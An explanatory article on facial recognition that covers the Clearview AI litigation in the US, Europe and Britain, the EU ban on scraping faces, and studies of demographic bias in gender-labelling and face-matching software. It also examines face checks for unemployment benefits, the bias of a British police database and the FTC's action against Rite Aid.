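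The settlement did much less to limit the collection itself. Clearview had to delete the faceprints it had made before it stopped serving private customers, but it could create them again where Illinois law allowed. The opt-out only requires Clearview to block a face from the search results. The five-year limits expire in May 2027.

A later federal class action against Clearview showed how a limit on customers can weaken the case for stricter rules. In March 2025 Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman approved a deal that gave the class a 23% stake in the company and put no new restrictions on it, over the objections of twenty-two states and the District of Columbia. She rejected complaints about the missing restrictions partly because the ACLU settlement had already limited Clearview's customers, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Clearview AI Gets Settlement Approved in Face-Scan Privacy Case*. The deal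 would also have given people who objected to the database a financial interest in its success.

By mid-July 2026, a federal appeals court had vacated the approval. The court held that a representative of the nationwide class should first have agreed to such "meager" benefits, as Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports.

### Whether making a faceprint is free speech

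The California suit tested Clearview's First Amendment argument more directly. In the Alameda County Superior Court's *Order re: Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2022), Judge Evelio Grillo divided the business into four steps: scraping the photos, analyzing the faces, keeping the database, and selling the information to police. Grillo saw nothing unlawful in the first or last step, but allowed the claims to proceed because of the middle two, which Grillo did not consider speech.

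The ACLU had made a similar argument in Illinois, comparing a faceprint to a DNA profile made from the traces someone leaves on a water bottle. The comparison works fairly well, because a person looking at a wedding photo online couldn't connect it by eye to every other picture of one of the guests.

Writing a law that covers Clearview but not ordinary search engines is harder, because they also copy and analyze public pages. A Canadian judge, Colin Feasby, faced this problem in Alberta. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI data harvesting not protected speech, says California appeals court* reports that Feasby rejected Clearview's challenge to an order against it, but also found parts of the province's privacy law unconstitutional and advised rewriting its exception for public information. The Illinois law avoids much of this difficulty because it regulates faceprints but not the copying of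 photos.

In May 2025 a California appeals court upheld Grillo's decision to let the suit proceed. Clearview had invoked a state law that allows early dismissal of suits aimed at speech on public issues. Bloomberg Law (2025) reported that the judges rejected this argument because Clearview's purpose was commercial and it delivered its results in confidence, forbidding customers to disclose them. Working privately and only for government agencies may have made Clearview's business look more responsible, but the secrecy made it harder to present the business as a contribution to public debate.

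The appeals court did not decide whether Clearview had violated anyone's privacy. To win that claim, the plaintiffs must show that they had a reasonable expectation of privacy and that the invasion was serious. Morgan Mitruka of the California Constitution Center argues in SCOCAblog's *Using Proposition 11 to revive California's privacy right* that they should win, but notes that courts rejected 80% of claims under the state's constitutional right to privacy between 2009 and 2021.

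### Europe's rules on collection

European regulators have acted against the database itself. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview €30.5 million for processing people's biometric data without a legal basis, failing to inform them and ignoring two requests for access, among other violations. According to the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*, a summary from the European Union's board of privacy regulators, these findings concern the company's service for law enforcement, so having only police customers was no defense.

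The fine may be difficult to collect. Clearview did not object to the decision, and the Dutch authority said the company could therefore no longer appeal. But Clearview's chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, called the decision "unlawful, devoid of due process and is unenforceable", according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog Over 'Illegal Database'* (2024).

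In Britain, the Information Commissioner fined Clearview AI £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice in May 2022. A tribunal overturned both the next year because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies. The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025. It held that collecting and sorting people's data for later use can count as monitoring their behavior, even if no human is watching. It also held that serving foreign police does not put a company outside the scope of British law. Clearview then won permission to appeal, according to the Commissioner's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

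Clearview argues in the Court of Appeal that it doesn't monitor anyone's behavior and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, October 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The order might have that effect partly because a faceprint doesn't show where a person lives, so Clearview would have trouble finding all the British residents among its billions of images. Its Illinois filter has a similar limit, since it can look for photos taken in the state but not for everyone who lives there.

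PimEyes faces a broader European rule in the EU's AI Act, which since February 2025 has banned AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of faces from the internet. The ban applies regardless of who the customers are, and even if a company doesn't scrape social media. If PimEyes argued that it built its database before the ban took effect, the argument would be weak, because the company sells alerts about newly published photos and must keep adding faces to provide them.

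Yet PimEyes is still online and claims on its home page to comply with EU privacy law. Köver reports that it charges German users €32.90 a month for up to 75 searches a day. Germany did not put its Federal Network Agency in charge of enforcing the ban until the summer of 2026. By October the agency had received one complaint about PimEyes and would not say whether it was investigating.

### Whether limiting the customers is enough

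A woman hiding from an abusive ex-partner is less safe if anyone with $29.99 can search for her face. The Illinois settlement prevents him from buying a Clearview subscription, but not a PimEyes one. It does not protect an activist who fears ICE, and government searches may soon reveal more. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes a tool that could extend a face search into automated research on a person's background and associates.

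A collection of faces can also leak, whoever its intended users are, and people can't change their faces the way they can change a stolen password. In August, Arntz (2026) reported in *9 million images of people's faces exposed by reverse lookup service* that a researcher had found an exposed database belonging to the people-finding service ClarityCheck.

The Dutch authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, would let police use facial recognition in exceptional cases if they ran the software and the database themselves under strict supervision, according to Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*. Police would then no longer rely on a private company to collect the photos. But if they could not scrape the web themselves, they would lose much of what makes Clearview useful, because they would not have photos of people who have never been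 arrested.

Grillo observed that it would arguably be unlawful, and perhaps an unconstitutional search, for California's police to do that scraping themselves with a program like Clearview's. If so, limiting the company to police customers still leaves a problem, because the police would be buying access to something they aren't allowed to build. Grillo noted the problem but said that a trial court is not the legislature.

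## Whether biased error can be fixed, and whether fixing it is enough

Clearview's critics worry about what face searches can do when they work, but CNN's stories on gender labels and unemployment benefits also dealt with software that fails some groups more than others. The vendors in those stories mostly blamed a shortage of data or denied that their own product had a problem. Elizabeth Daniel Vasquez of Brooklyn Defender Services, a public defender organization, objected to states adopting a tool they knew worked less well for some people. Her objection implies that states should wait for proof that it works equally well for everyone. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of New York University's AI Now Institute, went further. She wanted to push back on "the idea that these systems should exist at all" when discussing software that infers gender from faces.

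### Software that labels gender

The 2019 story on gender labels drew on *How Computers See Gender*, in which Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker tested four commercial services. They collected 2,450 Instagram photos, 350 for each of seven hashtags that people had put on their own pictures. They counted a label as correct if it matched the hashtag, so "female" was correct for both "woman" and "transwoman".

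| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| woman | 99.4% | 95.1% | 98.6% | 100.0% | 98.3% |
| man | 95.4% | 98.3% | 97.4% | 99.4% | 97.6% |
| transwoman | 90.6% | 77.4% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 87.3% |
| transman | 61.7% | 76.0% | 71.4% | 72.8% | 70.5% |

Scheuerman and colleagues suspected that the vendors' training photos left out trans people, or at least those who don't look conventionally male or female. Where each vendor draws the line between the two labels may also explain some of the errors. Amazon and Clarifai made almost the same number of mistakes on the 700 trans-tagged photos, 167 and 163. But 134 of Amazon's were on trans men, while Clarifai's were split about evenly between trans men and trans women. Amazon also mislabeled more men than women, while Clarifai did the opposite. Amazon's software seems biased toward "female", and correcting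 that would probably make it less accurate on trans women. IBM made only 120 mistakes on the same photos, so it was also possible to make fewer mistakes overall.

The other three hashtags were "agender", "genderqueer" and "nonbinary". The researchers set the accuracy for these at 0% without measuring it, because the services could answer only "male" or "female". More training data would not help unless those options changed too. One genderqueer person had written in capitals that nobody should call them a girl, and every service labeled them female.

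Limbik, a startup that analyzes short videos, was building software with a third label, "other". That could produce some correct answers. But if a woman and a nonbinary person look alike in their photos, software that has only the photos will give both the same label, and it will be wrong about at least one of them however many labels it has. Os Keyes, a graduate student at the University of Washington who studies gender and technology, similarly told CNN that "you could add a million categories" and still not be able to work out someone's gender from their face.

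Kyle Martinowich, a vice president at Clarifai, said that no training data existed for trans people and that collecting it wasn't worth the cost, though Clarifai would build such a product for a customer who supplied the money and data. He was probably too pessimistic about the data, since CNN counted more than seven million Instagram posts tagged "trans". But copying those posts without permission would draw the same complaint people make about Clearview.

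More photos would not answer Keyes's objection. Clarifai had trained its software on over 30 million images, each marked as masculine or feminine by three people. If trans people appeared in proportion to their share of American adults, which CNN put at 0.6%, about 180,000 of those images already showed a trans person. The labels recorded how strangers read each face, so the software learned to predict what strangers would think. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) argues that researchers who only add new labels still neglect the relationship between the software and the person it classifies, because gender is a matter of self-identification. Asking people their gender is often easier than predicting it from a photo. The Indian dating app Woo asked its users, then checked their answers by running Amazon's gender labels on their photos, although Amazon's developer guide said the feature was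 not designed to categorize anyone's gender identity.

How much the errors matter depends on the use. A shop that wants to know roughly how many women walk down an aisle can tolerate them, since some of the mistakes cancel out. Clarifai was also talking to companies with single-sex dormitories about alerting a guard when someone who appeared to be the wrong gender came in. Its software mislabeled 4.9% of the photos tagged "woman", classifying them as male. At that rate, it would flag about 15 residents in a dormitory of 300 women, probably the same 15 every day, because the mistake depends on how they look. For trans women, the error rate was 22.6%. Keyes said such a system would put trans people "on a collision course with law enforcement".

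IBM appeared to have stopped offering facial analysis by the time the story ran, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire its gender labels.

### Whether facial recognition is less accurate for people of color

CNN repeatedly reported that facial recognition is less accurate for people of color. The best-known study behind this claim, *Gender Shades* (2018) by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested how accurately software labels a face's gender, not how accurately it recognizes people. Software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++ mislabeled up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini (2019) told a congressional committee that media in over 40 countries had covered the research.

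NIST tested facial recognition itself in December 2019 and found that most algorithms differed in accuracy across demographic groups. False match rates were often 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. The gap depended heavily on the algorithm, and some algorithms developed in Asia showed little difference between Asian and white faces. CNN's statement was therefore right about most facial recognition software, but it did not establish that any particular product was biased.

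To measure a differential in false matches, a tester compares photos of different people within each group and counts the false matches. One simple summary divides the worst group's rate by the best group's:

differential = highest false match rate / lowest false match rate

NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a running set of tests with tables last updated in March 2025, does this for groups defined by sex, age and region of birth. It sets each algorithm's threshold to produce about one false match in 33,000 comparisons overall. That overall figure can hide a great deal. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk by the NIST scientist Patrick Grother, gives results for a March 2023 algorithm from the vendor Innovatrics. It falsely matched Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 16,000 comparisons, and Nigerian women over 65 about once in 72:

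(1/72) / (1/16,000) ≈ 222

Those two groups differ in age and sex as well as country of birth, so race alone does not explain the gap, and "people of color" is too coarse a category to describe what the tests found. NIST had already reported in 2019 that false matches were more common among women, the elderly and the very young.

The stories also didn't specify which type of error was involved, and the two types have different causes. According to NIST, false non-matches depend strongly on picture quality. A camera that underexposes dark skin, or isn't adjusted for very tall or short people, can make the software miss true matches more often in one group. Whoever runs the camera can fix much of that. Differences in false match rates appear even with excellent photos, and can arise when a developer trains the software on too few faces from a group. Grother notes that some Chinese algorithms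 have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which supports the vendors' view that training data is much of the problem. Still, the Innovatrics algorithm came out more than three years after NIST had told the whole industry, in its report, what to look for.

### Face checks for unemployment benefits

When Metz reported on ID.me in July 2021, unemployment agencies in 27 states had signed contracts with it and 25 were using it. Blake Hall, its chief executive, said that 85% of claimants could verify their identity immediately. The other 15% had to show their documents to a person on a video call.

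Hall also said that the matching software was over 99% accurate. Both figures could be right, because people also fail for reasons other than the face match. Erin Murphy, an acupuncturist in Colorado, had trouble uploading her documents and then waited for days to reach someone by video. Don Lyon, a General Motors worker in Michigan, did fail the face comparison, and thought it might be because he had gained about 30 pounds and grown a full beard since his license photo. A better algorithm might have helped Lyon, but not Murphy or the 15% of American adults who had no smartphone.

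On racial bias, Hall cited an internal test on hundreds of people who had failed the face check for the Social Security website. It found no statistically significant evidence of bias. This is weak reassurance. A group's failure rate depends on how many of its members tried, which a sample of failures cannot show. Hundreds of faces may also be too few. Suppose a check rejects 10 of 200 white users and 20 of 200 Black users. The standard test divides the difference between the two rates by the variation one would expect from chance:

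z = (0.10 − 0.05) / √(0.075 × 0.925 × 2/200) ≈ 1.90

The usual cutoff for significance is 1.96, so a company could double the rejection rate for Black users and still report no significant difference.

The differences NIST found in false match rates also make some people easier to impersonate. If the software confuses young women from one country with one another more often than it confuses other people, a thief of similar age and background has a better chance of using one of their stolen IDs.

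States accepted these problems because they feared fraud. The Labor Department's inspector general estimated that about $87 billion of $873 billion in federal unemployment money could go out improperly, a significant part of it through fraud. ID.me put fraud at up to half of all claims, which Metz called "astonishingly large if true". As evidence that face checks worked, Hall said would-be fraudsters "go away" when they have to face a camera. But Steve Gray of the National Employment Law Project had heard from honest claimants who also gave up, and said there was no good way to tell why people abandoned their applications. To tell fraudsters from honest claimants, a state could contact a random sample of the people who dropped out and check their identities some other way.

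Eric Watkins, a software quality-assurance engineer in Colorado, refused the check on privacy grounds, so proof of equal accuracy would not have changed his mind. He hadn't received any of the $6,490 he said he was owed.

ID.me had stressed that it made only one-to-one comparisons, but its position weakened in January 2022, when Hall disclosed that the company also searched new users' selfies against a database of faces to catch people enrolling under several names. A false match in the database search can cast suspicion on an honest claimant, so the demographic differences in error rates that NIST measured directly put people applying for money at risk.

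The IRS had planned to require ID.me for access to online tax accounts. On 7 February 2022, after members of both parties in Congress objected, the agency said it would move away from facial recognition by an outside company. Later that month it let people verify their identity in a live video interview instead. It kept ID.me as a provider, so the main change was that taxpayers could refuse the selfie. In March 2023 the Labor Department's inspector general warned that face checks by state contractors could deny some groups equal access to unemployment benefits. That year the department began offering states an alternative, with identity checks through the government's own Login.gov service and in person at post offices. This was close to what Olga Akselrod of the ACLU had asked for in Metz's story, when she questioned whether states had looked for more accessible ways to stop fraud.

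### Bias in the British police database

British police search a national database of more than 19 million custody photos with software from the vendor Cognitec. In December 2025 the government published the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of that software. The laboratory measured how often a search for someone who isn't in the database returns a match. Quinn, in *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias*, gives the rates at a low match threshold as 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men, according to The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025).

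National police leaders had already reduced the bias by raising the match threshold, but they reversed the decision after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the share of searches returning a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The complaint had some basis, because a stricter threshold loses some true matches. But the figures don't show how many of the lost leads were correct, and the setting the forces chose produced extra false matches, mostly of Asian people and Black women.

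They also had old software. Cognitec released their version in 2020 and has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Vendors promise that their products will improve, but that does little for people whose police force doesn't install the updates.

The findings were also not disclosed quickly. In *Police* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, policing minister Sarah Jones said that the Home Office had received initial results in March 2024. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, heard about the bias only in late November 2025. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), it called it "disappointing" not to have known sooner.

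The Home Office says it has since bought an algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The laboratory also tested software from Idemia, which the Home Office intends to use in a new national service. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, over a range of thresholds, this software found every true match and made no false ones for any group. This is good evidence that a vendor can remove most of the difference between groups seen in the Cognitec software, but it does not prove that the remaining error rate is zero. If a tester runs n searches and sees no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. With 1,000 searches per group, that would be 0.3%, more than seven times the old software's rate for white people.

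Essex Police were more cautious with real-time facial recognition. They paused it after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, Biometric Update reports.

### When equal error rates produce unequal harm

Even software with the same false match rate for everyone can produce more wrong results for one group. Grother gives an example with a database of 100,000 people, 20,000 from one group and 80,000 from another. For simplicity, people match falsely only within their own group. The software makes one false match per 100,000 comparisons in the smaller group and one per 10 million in the larger. A thousand searches for people from each group then produce:

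smaller group: 1,000 × 20,000 × (1 / 100,000) = 200 false matches

larger group: 1,000 × 80,000 × (1 / 10,000,000) = 8 false matches

If the vendor fixes the software so that both groups have the lower rate, the smaller group's total falls from 200 to 2. But the larger group still has 8, because each search for one of its members compares that person with four times as many people like them. If police arrest members of one group more often, that group will make up more of a custody database and its members will face more false matches. Officers can widen the gap by running more searches for its members.

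The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for people it suspected of shoplifting, and the system produced thousands of false matches. Staff confronted customers and searched an 11-year-old girl. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* notes that false positive rates were higher in stores serving mostly Black and Asian communities. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission barred the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. Better software would have spared many of those customers, but Rite Aid also chose which stores to watch, whose photos to put on its watchlist and what its employees did after an alert.
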